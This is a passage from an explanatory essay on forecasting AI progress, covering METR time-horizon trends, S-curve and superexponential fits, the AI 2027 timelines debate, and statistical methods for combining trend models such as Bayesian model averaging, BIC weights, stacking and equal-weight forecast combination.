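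The forecast for the best scaffolds was therefore about 6 points too high. That is less than the route's typical backtest error of 9.5 points, even though the forecast looked 11 months ahead and some of the test windows lasted only two months. This is a good result, though a little less good when measured by failures, because the best model left 19% of the problems unsolved, almost 50% more than the 13% forecast. The developers' scores can't be used to check the 54% forecast, because they don't come from the simple scaffold it assumed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that scaffold had reached about 33% when the best public one reached 62%.

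Pimpale and colleagues fitted their forecast almost entirely to AI models that came before reasoning models, and they warned that progress might therefore be faster than they predicted. After reasoning models arrived, several broader measures sped up, but the leading scores on this benchmark were lower than forecast. A forecaster can know that the underlying process is about to change without knowing how a particular benchmark will respond.

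### An S-curve for time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve, the kind of curve that Epoch left out, to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 record-setting AI models. An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, so on this curve the slowdown had begun eight months before the preprint appeared. METR had argued that its data showed no slowdown.

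The S-curve's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. They fitted the S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had minimised squared errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds 144 squared minutes to the total, while missing a one-minute horizon by 10% adds 0.01. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few AI models, though METR's method gives them no more weight than the early ones. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both errors are in-sample.

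Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They base their positive argument on a model in which overall capability is the product of k technologies. Each technology follows its own S-curve, and they take off at regular intervals. At first the logarithm of capability rises at a constant rate, so growth looks exponential. The rate then falls steadily towards zero as one technology after another matures. In this model, exponential growth lasts only while new breakthroughs arrive.

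They fitted a version with two technologies, basic training and reasoning, and estimated their inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. This version's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. METR had put the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that passes close to that point two months after its inflection must have a ceiling below about 4.6 hours. METR added GPT-5.2 on 4 February, five days before the preprint's date, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, according to its update log. Lee puts their horizons at about 6 and 12 hours, both above that ceiling. The 15 models in the fit ran only to November 2025, so a quick check of METR's page would already have raised doubts about the curve.

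Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks, since Lee's figure for GPT-5 is about 3 hours. Raising the ceiling in proportion gives about 6 hours, which is still half the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 but just inside that model's very wide confidence interval.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the preprint first among forecasts that wrongly predicted a plateau. The list also includes United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off, and annual forecasts that solar power was about to stop growing. According to the post, every exponential must end, but that is no reason to expect it to end when someone fits a curve to it.

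This criticism is right about the fitted curve but applies less to the argument for fragility. Claude Opus 4.6 was also above the earlier exponential trend, so neither side's curve predicted it. The version with two technologies was also still consistent with the data after the spring, because it predicted no visible slowdown before July.

Later evidence counts against that version too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, and Epoch's index reached its record the same month. This is a loose test, because METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, a forecaster who picked the curve with the lowest in-sample error in February would have picked the one that failed within two weeks.

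### When the process may change

When a curve has predicted best in a backtest, a forecaster has good reason to use it as the default for the same measure, over about the same length of time, as long as the process that produced the past data continues unchanged. For Epoch's curves, that length is six months. The SWE-bench forecast shows that a curve can stay accurate for longer, but it is only one case.

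There are specific reasons to doubt that the process is stable now. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found a speed-up at Anthropic and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. Its best guess, which outsiders cannot check, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research.

If the estimate is roughly right, better AI models now help to produce the next ones, an effect that was small or absent for most of the record. This feedback does not automatically favour the accelerating curves. They nearly won Epoch's backtest because progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which is a different cause, and their fitted curvature is a poor guide to how strong the new feedback will be.

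A curve can also stay accurate on a benchmark while becoming a worse guide to the work people care about. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed new evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to OpenAI's data on its internal work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed there with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A backtest on METR's tasks could not have revealed this difference. OpenAI's data come from one company, but they measure something closer to what an employer would pay for.

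Astral Codex Ten proposes using Lindy's law to estimate how long a trend will last when its causes are unclear. The law says that a process will typically continue for about as long as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + s) of lasting another s years. If the current trend is dated from 2019, it is seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

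The answer depends heavily on the starting date. In Epoch's best-performing curve, a new trend starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024. That trend is about two years old, and the same rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within the next two years. It could end by speeding up as easily as by slowing down.

Neither figure is precise enough to plan around. But even at the lower one, someone ordering chips two years ahead faces more than a one-in-five chance that the curve that did best in the backtest will no longer apply when the chips arrive. That person needs to know how much probability to give the other curves, which a backtest's ranking doesn't provide.

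## Weighting trends by posterior support

Bayesian model averaging provides those probabilities. The forecaster gives each trend model a probability before looking at the data, raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicts the data, and mixes the models' forecasts in the resulting proportions.

### From prior to mixture

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the standard formulas before criticising the method. The trend models are written M₁, M₂ and so on, and the data y. The forecaster first chooses prior probabilities p(M_k) that sum to one. Equal priors are a common choice when nothing favours any particular curve.

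The next step is to work out each model's marginal likelihood, the probability it gives to the data:

p(y | M_k) = ∫ p(y | θ, M_k) · p(θ | M_k) dθ

Here θ stands for the curve's parameters and p(θ | M_k) for their prior. The integral averages the likelihood over every parameter value the forecaster thought possible beforehand, instead of using only the best-fitting ones. This penalizes flexible curves. A quadratic can bend up or down by any amount, so much of its prior falls on bends that the data contradict, which lowers the average.

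Posterior support is the prior times the marginal likelihood, rescaled so that the total is one:

w_k = p(M_k | y) = p(y | M_k) · p(M_k) / Σ_j p(y | M_j) · p(M_j)

The forecast of a future quantity Δ is then the mixture

p(Δ | y) = Σ_k w_k · p(Δ | M_k, y).

Mohammadi (2026), in *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling*, uses the same method to approximate expensive computer simulations and gives the mixture's mean and variance. If model k predicts a mean of μ_k with standard deviation σ_k,

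mean: m = Σ_k w_k·μ_k

variance = Σ_k w_k·σ_k² + Σ_k w_k·(μ_k − m)².

The first sum in the variance is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second is the disagreement between them. A forecaster who picks one curve leaves out the second sum. Mohammadi also uses the second sum to run the next simulation at the point where the models disagree most. A developer fitting scaling laws could choose its next training run the same way, but someone extrapolating a trend over time has to wait for the next data point.

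### Weights from the BIC

The integral is often hard to compute, so forecasters commonly approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion. Suppose a curve with k parameters fits n observations. Plotted against any one parameter, the likelihood is a peak, and the peak's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as data come in. The average over the prior is then roughly the height of the peat times, for each parameter, the share of the prior's range that the peak covers. In logarithms,

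ln p(y | M) ≈ ln L − (k/2)·ln n + constant,

where L is the likelihood at the best fit. Multiplying by −2 and dropping the constant gives the BIC, so the marginal likelihood is roughly proportional to exp(−BIC/2). With equal priors,

w_k = exp(−BIC_k/2) / Σ_j exp(−BIC_j/2).

All the curves must be fit to the same numbers. A BIC from a fit to demand is not comparable with one from a fit to the logarithm of demand.

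The company with three trends for compute demand can now replace its rough weights. Suppose the BICs are as follows (these numbers are invented too):

| Trend | Demand in two years | BIC | exp(−(BIC − 18.6)/2) | Posterior support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 3 times today's | 21.8 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Steady | 8 times today's | 20.0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Accelerating | 20 times today's | 18.6 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

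The mixture's mean is 14.5 times today's demand. The between-model standard deviation, which is the square root of the second sum in the variance, is 6.8.

None of the trends predicts the mean of 14.5. Suppose each trend's forecast has a standard deviation of 2. The mixture then gives a probability of only about 6% to demand between 11 and 17 times today's, because that range lies between the steady and accelerating trends. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give it 33%. Reporting the mean with an error bar therefore suggests that demand is most likely to be near 14.5, when the mixture makes values there less likely than those on either side.

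The median is sensitive to the choice of priors. It is 20 here, but if the company had used its earlier weights (a quarter, a half and a quarter) as priors, posterior support would be 0.09, 0.45 and 0.46, and the median would fall to 8. The probability that demand passes ten times today's level would fall much less, from 59% to 46%.

The BIC approximation is reliable only when n is much larger than k, and most AI trends have few observations. With 16 observations, a single surprising release could raise the accelerating trend's squared errors by 9%, which would eliminate its lead over the steady trend. The constant that BIC drops depends on the parameter priors and doesn't shrink as data arrive, so in a small sample it can matter more than the penalty for extra parameters that BIC keeps.

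Other approximations give different weights. In 1978, Akaike proposed using AIC in the same formula, according to Yao and colleagues. If the steady trend has two parameters and the others three, switching from BIC to AIC with 16 observations raises the accelerating trend's weight from 0.59 to 0.65. Leave-one-out scores can also replace the marginal likelihood. The best of the four shapes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* would then get about 400 times the weight of the worst, or 20 times if METR's older AI models are included. Yao and colleagues recommend allowing for the uncertainty in such scores before turning them into weights.

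### What the mathematics guarantees

Two results hold whatever the outcomes turn out to be. One concerns the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Suppose outcomes arrive one at a time and the forecaster updates the weights after each. Let π_k be the prior probability of model k and q_k,t the probability it gives to outcome t. Just before outcome t, the weight of model k is proportional to π_k times the product of its earlier q's, so the mixture gives outcome t a probability of

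Σ_k π_k·q_k,1 ⋯ q_k,t / Σ_k π_k·q_k,1 ⋯ q_k,t−1.

When the forecaster multiplies these fractions together for all T outcomes, each numerator cancels the next denominator. What remains is Σ_k π_k·q_k,1 ⋯ q_k,T. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms, for every model k,

log score of the mixture ≥ log score of model k − ln(1/π_k).

If three models start with equal prior weights, the mixture's cumulative log score trails that of the best model in hindsight by at most ln 3, or about 1.10. This bound doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, and it holds even if all three models are wrong.

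A shortfall of 1.10 is negligible over 100 forecasts, but in a single forecast it means that the mixture may give the outcome only a third of the probability that the best model gave it. People planning compute two years ahead are closer to the single-forecast case. If they make a new two-year forecast every six months, they make three more before they learn how the first one did, and the proof no longer applies directly. They can restore a guarantee by keeping four separate mixtures and updating each only on its own outcomes, but this raises the bound on the total shortfall to 4.4.

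The other result concerns squared error. Let f_k be the forecast of model k, f̄ the weighted average of the forecasts, and y the outcome. Write each error as f_k − y = (f_k − f̄) + (f̄ − y), square it and average over the models. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from f̄ average to zero, which leaves

(f̄ − y)² = Σ_k w_k·(f_k − y)² − Σ_k w_k·(f_k − f̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Averaging therefore does at least as well as picking a curve at random with the same weights, and its advantage grows as the curves' forecasts move further apart.

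This result is weaker than it may sound, because the mean forecast can still do worse than a single trend. If demand turns out to be 8 times today's, the three trends have an average squared error of 87.8 and a spread of 45.9, so the mean forecast of 14.5 has a squared error of 41.9, while the steady trend's error is zero. The mean beats all three trends only if demand ends up between about 11.2 and 17.2 times today's level, which is almost exactly the range to which the mixture assigns low probability.

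The log-score bound limits how far the mixture can fall behind the best model, and the squared-error identity compares the average forecast with a typical curve, so neither result shows that the average beats the best model.

### When the weights mislead

Posterior support can change a great deal even when the curves' forecasts don't. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 10. This prior is nearly flat over that range. Widening it to 100 or 1,000 leaves the estimate almost unchanged but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, because the wider prior covers far more values that the data rule out.

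In the compute example, suppose the company had allowed a range ten times wider for the accelerating trend's curvature, and this had divided that trend's marginal likelihood by ten. The trend's weight would drop from 0.59 to 0.13, and the steady trend's would rise to 0.62. The mean forecast would fall from 14.5 to 8.2, although each trend would still predict what it did before. The chance of passing ten times today's demand would fall below 20%, the level at which the company should reserve a second site. Most forecasters lack firm views on how wide a prior for curvature should be, so they should at least try several widths and report how much the weights change.

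Near-duplicate curves distort the weights in a simpler way. If the company adds a second accelerating curve with the same BIC and almost the same forecast, and gives all four curves equal priors, acceleration's combined weight rises from 59% to 74%, even though the company has learned nothing new about demand. Splitting one prior share between the two similar curves fixes this, but someone has to decide which curves count as similar. The same problem would arise with the eight curves that Epoch AI backtested, where equal priors would put at least half the probability on curves that bend smoothly upwards and none on a plateau.

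Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidates is the true process, though the forecaster doesn't know which. Statisticians call this the M-closed case. In the M-open case, the forecaster knows that the truth is not on the list but can't write it down. Fitting simple curves to the history of AI progress is surely an M-open problem. Yao and colleagues note that, with enough data, Bayesian model averaging then puts all its weight on the candidate closest to the truth, even if that candidate is wrong. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which a model's log score falls short of the true process's score.

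Small differences in score can concentrate the posterior weight on one curve because they add up. If one wrong curve scores 0.05 better per observation than another, the odds in its favour are about 150 to 1 after 100 observations and 22,000 to 1 after 200. The weight shifts to that curve even if a mixture of the two would predict better than either. Stacking avoids this particular failure because it chooses weights for the performance of the mixture.

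The last problem matters most for extrapolation. Posterior support depends on how well the curves predicted observations inside the data range, but their forecasts differ mainly outside it. In the example with the two invented power laws for training loss, ten runs with 2% noise would on average add at most 1.25 to the log odds of the correct law. With equal priors, that gives odds of only about 3.5 to 1, even though the two laws' forecasts of the compute needed are far apart.

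Large differences in support can be just as unhelpful. For the three curves fitted earlier to record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, weighting by BIC would have put more than 99.999% of the weight on the separate lines. The mixture would therefore have missed November's record by as much as the separate lines did, even though the quadratic came much closer. This confidence was unjustified from the start, because successive releases are not independent and the analysts had already seen the break.

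### The weight on faster-than-exponential growth

When the data are this inconclusive, the forecast depends largely on the priors. The longest-running dispute over such a prior is about whether METR's time horizon will grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling is easier than the last.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, recalls in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that the original timelines forecast put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on something slower. He now puts about 90% on superexponential growth.

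These weights describe growth in relation to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an allowance for better algorithms and data. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. With d = 1, growth is exponential. With d below 1, infinitely many doublings need only a finite amount, since

1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

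If effective compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate and the next doubling takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 27 months with d = 0.85, 50 months with d = 0.92, and 33 years with d = 0.99. A forecaster could therefore be certain that growth is superexponential without knowing whether that matters this decade.

The AI Futures Project's model shows the same sensitivity. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but says there is little data on how strong it will be.

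Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued after the release of GPT-5 in 2025 that a superexponential fit to METR's measurements deserves a weight of no more than about 5%. He objects only to measuring how much the trend has steepened so far and projecting further steepening from that. He considers superexponential growth fairly likely at some point, because AI will speed up AI research, and he accepts that the trend may soon be faster than it was.

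His main reason is that the cause of the recent steepening should be temporary. Developers had begun training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. They started with little compute for this stage and could increase it very quickly, but only until it was comparable to the compute used for the rest of training. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. A new technique could produce another burst, but Hilton argues that we can't infer how often such techniques appear from the shape of the current burst.

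Hilton also argues for the exponential on theoretical grounds. A task twice as long gives an AI model feedback half as often, so training a model to do it should take about twice as much compute. If compute grows exponentially, the time horizon should too. He recommends fitting an exponential to a period about as long as the forecast, such as the last five years of data for a five-year forecast, with wide error bars on the slope.

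A member of the AI Futures Project replied that he mostly agreed about the data, which he thought barely distinguished the two hypotheses. The project based its weight on superexponential growth on a conceptual argument rather than the data. The argument is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning, noticing mistakes and changing approach. Going from one-hour projects to ten-hour projects requires many new skills, but someone who can make steady progress for a million years already has nearly all the skills needed for ten million. Each tenfold increase in project length should therefore be easier than the last.

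Hilton doubts that such all-purpose skills exist. A ten-million-year project might be much harder than ten separate million-year projects, because someone has to combine ten intricate results. He compares the argument to expecting chess programs to improve ever faster once they have mastered tactics, which did not happen. The reply was that the chess comparison concerns play far above human level, while the forecast concerns reaching the level of top humans. Both sides relied mostly on intuition here. In the AXRP interview, Lifland describes setting d by first judging the relative difficulty of various jumps in task length, without looking at the value of d those judgements would imply. This sensibly guards against choosing the answer first, but it doesn't make the judgements more accurate.

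### Does superhuman AI need an infinite horizon?

The second conceptual argument concerns an AI that can complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%. Such an AI has an infinite X% time horizon, as an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential before such an AI exists.

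In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader spelled out a simple model behind this idea. Suppose the quality of work rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. The AI starts at a higher level, a₀ against the human's h₀, but improves more slowly with time, at a rate a against h. The human catches up after

t = (a₀ − h₀)/(h − a),

which serves as the AI's time horizon. As a approaches h, the denominator goes to zero and the horizon shoots up to infinity, even if the AI itself is improving smoothly. The reader objected that real returns to extra time are not linear. They usually diminish and may hit a ceiling, for humans and AI alike.

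Hilton objects that a system that completes million-year tasks 99% of the time must do worse on ten-million-year tasks, which are at least as hard as ten of the million-year tasks in a row. On the simplest assumption, that a longer task is equivalent to a series of million-year tasks, its success rate would fall to 90% at ten million years and to 50% at about 69 million, so its horizon would be enormous but finite. The AI Futures Project member conceded that this was his main reason for doubting a truly infinite horizon, though he thought the answer might depend on whether the definition limits cost and speed.

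A finite horizon weakens the case for superexponential growth. At 2,000 working hours to a year, going from METR's 16 hours to 69 million years takes 33 doublings. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, and at four months, 33 doublings take 11 years. An ordinary exponential could therefore reach a plainly superhuman level in the 2030s, if it lasted that long.

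The end-point argument is also partly circular. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that if superintelligence requires superexponential growth, one could just as well conclude that the current trajectory won't lead to superintelligence. It still considers superexponential growth plausible, mainly because an AI that could do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it.

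### What the newer evidence changes

Some later results count against the curve in *AI 2027*. In August 2025 GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, whereas that curve reached four hours by the end of the year. This is strong evidence against that curve. The forum user tdko called it strong evidence against the superexponential model, but a superexponential curve with d nearer to 1 would have fit the same result. Naam finds that the *AI 2027* curve also overestimates how fast task length grew in OpenAI's internal work in 2026.

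Even the apparent steepening in METR's data depends partly on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons more than earlier models'. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%, which is only about a third of a doubling. But because it lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones, it reduced the trend's curvature as well as its level.

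Other evidence favours acceleration. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that superexponential growth is well under way for software tasks whose results are easy to check. On such tasks an AI can keep testing its work and correcting mistakes, so a few bad decisions need not ruin a long project. This ability to recover from mistakes is close to the general skill that Hilton doubted, although so far the claim covers only tasks with good feedback.

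Hilton has since raised mathematics as a possible counterexample. He quotes Noam Brown, who observed that the time people need to solve the problems AI could solve grew tenfold a year, from about five seconds for school arithmetic to about 100 minutes for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. On that trend, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in perhaps 2028, but it solved one in 2026. Hilton writes that careful confirmation of such a break from the trend would be substantial evidence against his view. That confirmation would have to correct for selection, since people hear about the open problems AI solves but not all the ones it attempts. He also notes that Epoch's mathematics index shows no acceleration over the same period, though an index can rise steadily while the time people need for the hardest problems AI solves jumps.

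The speed-up at Anthropic is harder to interpret. According to thezvi, METR attributes it mostly to AI doing AI research, and Hilton always allowed for that kind of feedback. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also treats this feedback separately from d, along with a future slowdown in the growth of compute and research staff that would slow the trend. Someone who uses the speed-up to lower d and then adds research automation counts the same acceleration twice.

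Much of the gap between 5% and 90% therefore arises because Hilton and Lifland are answering different questions. Hilton's figure is for extrapolating the curvature of a short record, and Lifland's is for the long-run relation between effective compute and task length, so a forecaster could accept both. But anyone building a mixture needs a single prior for the accelerating curve, and that choice can affect the result more than the data do. In the compute example, with the rest of the prior split equally among the other trends, a 5% prior for acceleration gives a posterior of 13%, and a 90% prior gives 96%. To move someone from 5% to 90%, the data would have to favour acceleration by about 10 points of BIC, but the accelerating and steady trends in the example differ by only 1.4.

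The AI Futures Project has responded by relying less on the time horizon. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, calls the disagreement over superexponential growth one of the method's huge weaknesses. The project now combines three estimates of when AI will fully automate coding, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The estimate based on programmers' speed-up gets the most weight, partly because its trend should stay closer to exponential. Each forecaster sets the weights by judgement rather than by posterior support.

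The three methods gave Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters to fit their existing views. All three methods also use the same model of how effective compute grows, so an error in that model would shift all three dates together.

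## Stacking, equal weights and shared errors

Posterior support depends on how well each trend model predicts the data by itself. A forecaster who plans to use a mixture can instead use stacking, which chooses the weights that make the mixture predict best. Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 for combining single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions.

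### How stacking chooses weights

The forecaster first fits every trend model n times, leaving out a different observation each time. After each fit, the forecaster records the probability density that the model gives to the observation it hasn't seen, written p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k). The result is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each model. Stacking then finds the weights that maximise the mixture's average log score over the rows,

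(1/n) · Σᵢ ln( Σ_k w_k · p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k) ),

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Finally, the forecaster refits the models to all the data and mixes their forecasts with those weights.

Because the logarithm applies to the whole mixture, a model with a poor overall record can still earn weight by doing well where the others fail. Pseudo-Bayesian model averaging, or pseudo-BMA, uses the same table but scores each model separately:

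w_k ∝ exp( Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k) ).

A variant called pseudo-BMA+ allows for the small number of observations. It assigns the observations random importance, recalculates each trend model's weight, repeats this many times and averages the results, which pulls the weights away from 0 and 1.

An invented example with 16 observations shows how far apart the methods can be:

| Held-out density | Steady trend | Accelerating trend |
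|---|---|---|
| Each of 12 observations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Each of the other 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Stacking gives the steady trend a weight of 81%, pseudo-BMA gives it 99.9%, and pseudo-BMA+ gives it about 90%. With only four observations, split in the same proportions, stacking would still give it 81%, but pseudo-BMA would give it 84%. Like posterior support, pseudo-BMA weight concentrates on one trend as data accumulate, even when the other trend keeps doing better on a quarter of the observations.

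### When no candidate is true

Yao and colleagues compared the methods in simulations where the true model was not among the candidates. In one, they drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates were normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. As observations accumulated, Bayesian model averaging shifted all its weight to the candidate with mean 3, whose expected log score is 0.08 per observation below that of the true distribution. Stacking kept weight on more than one candidate. A 60–40 mix of the candidates with means 3 and 4, for example, scores only about 0.01 below the true distribution. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had the better log score except when there were extremely few observations.

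They also added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4, keeping the sample at 15 observations. The duplicates made the forecasts from Bayesian model averaging worse but left those from stacking unchanged, apart from numerical noise.

In another simulation, closer to ordinary forecasting, the outcome depended weakly on 15 variables, and each of 15 candidate models used just one of them. Stacking seemed to do best even in small samples. Bayesian model averaging beat picking a single model at first, but lost that advantage as its weight concentrated on one candidate. When Yao and colleagues added the true model to the candidates, most methods identified it given enough data. Bayesian model averaging still did poorly because of the priors on the models' parameters.

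Yao and colleagues therefore recommend stacking, and their reasons also apply to AI trends. But they prefer to fit one larger model that contains the candidates where that is practical. For instance, a forecaster could fit only a quadratic, with a prior that favours little curvature, instead of mixing it with a straight line. The forecaster would then have no weights to choose.

Small samples are a more serious problem. Yao and colleagues found leave-one-out scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. A quadratic has four parameters, counting the noise level, so it needs about 20 observations by this standard. The earlier fits to records on Epoch's index had only 16.

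### Holding out the future

Leaving out one point at a time also tests the wrong skill, as it did with the four shapes for METR's trend. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) concludes that, for time series, this procedure essentially measures interpolation.

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe the alternative. The forecaster chooses a minimum history of L observations and a forecast distance of M observations. After each observation i from L onwards, the forecaster fits the models to everything up to i and scores their predictions of the next M. With N observations in all, the total score is

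Σ ln p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊M | y₁, …, yᵢ), for i from L to N − M.

Stacking can use these densities in place of the leave-one-out ones.

The sum has only N − M − L + 1 terms. Bürkner and colleagues simulated series of 200 observations and required a history of 25, which left 175 forecasts of the next observation. The 16 records on Epoch's index, with a history of eight and forecasts four records ahead, leave only five forecasts, which overlap. Counting in calendar time doesn't help, because Epoch AI's backtest of the index spanned only 22 months, too short to score a single two-year forecast.

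With one held-out outcome, stacking selects a single model, because it gives all the weight to whichever model gave that outcome the highest density. If the three curves fitted earlier to Epoch's records had equally wide forecasts, stacking on the June 2026 outcome alone would put all the weight on the separate lines for reasoning and other models, while stacking on the November outcome alone would put it all on the quadratic.

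The theory behind stacking doesn't help much here. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, proved that as data accumulate, the stacking weights approach those that minimise expected loss. But their proof assumes independent observations, and successive AI releases are not independent.

A more flexible version, hierarchical stacking, lets the weights depend on other variables. *BayesBlend* (Haines and Goold, 2024) provides software for it. A forecaster could use it to give the straight line more weight at six months than at two years, but this would require many more two-year outcomes than anyone has.

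### Two forecasts and their correlation

How much any combination can gain depends on whether the errors cancel. Bates and Granger worked this out in 1969 for two forecasts of airline traffic, in a paper that Cambridge University Press later republished as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, and the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w, the combined error has variance

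w²·σ₁² + (1 − w)²·σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)·ρ·σ₁·σ₂,

which is lowest when

w = (σ₂² − ρ·σ₁·σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρ·σ₁·σ₂).

Take standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2. The better forecast alone has a variance of 1.00, and the combinations do as follows:

| Correlation of errors | Variance with equal weights | Best weight on the better forecast | Variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
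| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 0.98 |

An equally weighted average of the two forecasts beats the better one only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.65. At a correlation of 0.9, the average is clearly worse than the better forecast, even though the two differ little in quality.

The weight of 1.29 in the last row means that the worse forecast gets a weight of −0.29. Its errors are mostly larger versions of the better forecast's errors, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the shared error. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that the weight is negative when the correlation between the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.83. Stacking of predictive distributions and Bayesian model averaging can't use negative weights, because these could produce negative probabilities.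 In this example, they would get their lowest squared error by using the better forecast alone.

Bates and Granger's airline data were a favourable case for averaging. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors for 1953. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had 150. The two methods' errors had a correlation of about 0.55, and in five of the twelve months one forecast was too high while the other was too low.

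### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A simple average of forecasts often beats a weighted one, even though the best weights can't in theory do worse than equal ones. Forecasters have to estimate those weights from past errors. Stock and Watson named the simple average's success the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and finds unanimous agreement that simple combinations are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

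Much of the explanation lies in the error of the estimated weights. If the estimated weight varies independently of the new forecasts y₁ and y₂, Claeskens and colleagues show that this adds

var(w) · var(y₁ − y₂)

to the variance of the combined error. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, var(y₁ − y₂) is 1.24, and the best weights improve on equal weights by only 0.04. A standard error of about 0.18 in the estimated weight wipes out that gain.

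Estimating a weight that precisely takes a lot of data. Suppose the forecaster estimates it by regression from n past outcomes, with independent, normally distributed errors and no limits on the weight. The expected variance of the combination is then about 0.87·(1 + 1/(n − 2)), so the forecaster needs about 24 past outcomes to match equal weights. With four, the number of separate six-month periods in two years, the variance would be 1.31, which is higher than that of either equal weights or the better forecast alone.

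Smith and Wallis (2009), quoted by Claeskens and colleagues, suggest a compromise for people who want to estimate weights, which is to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. The forecaster then only has to estimate how accurate each forecast is. In the example, this gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41 and a variance of 0.88, almost the lowest possible.

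Other explanations also apply to AI trends. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work showing that equal weights can outperform weights fitted to past data when every model is wrong and the process changes, because the best weights for the past may not suit the future. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) notes that some researchers trace the puzzle to cases where equal and optimal weights perform similarly anyway, which would make it less surprising.

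Equal weighting still depends on a sensible list of forecasts. If the standard deviations were 1 and 3 instead of 1.0 and 1.2, with the same correlation of 0.5, the simple average would have a variance of 3.25, more than three times that of the better forecast. Near-duplicate curves also distort an equally weighted average. Someone averaging trends should therefore first remove implausible curves and group similar ones, or else report the median. Most of the evidence for simple averages comes from single-number forecasts, so it supports mixing whole distributions equally less strongly.

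### When every trend misses together

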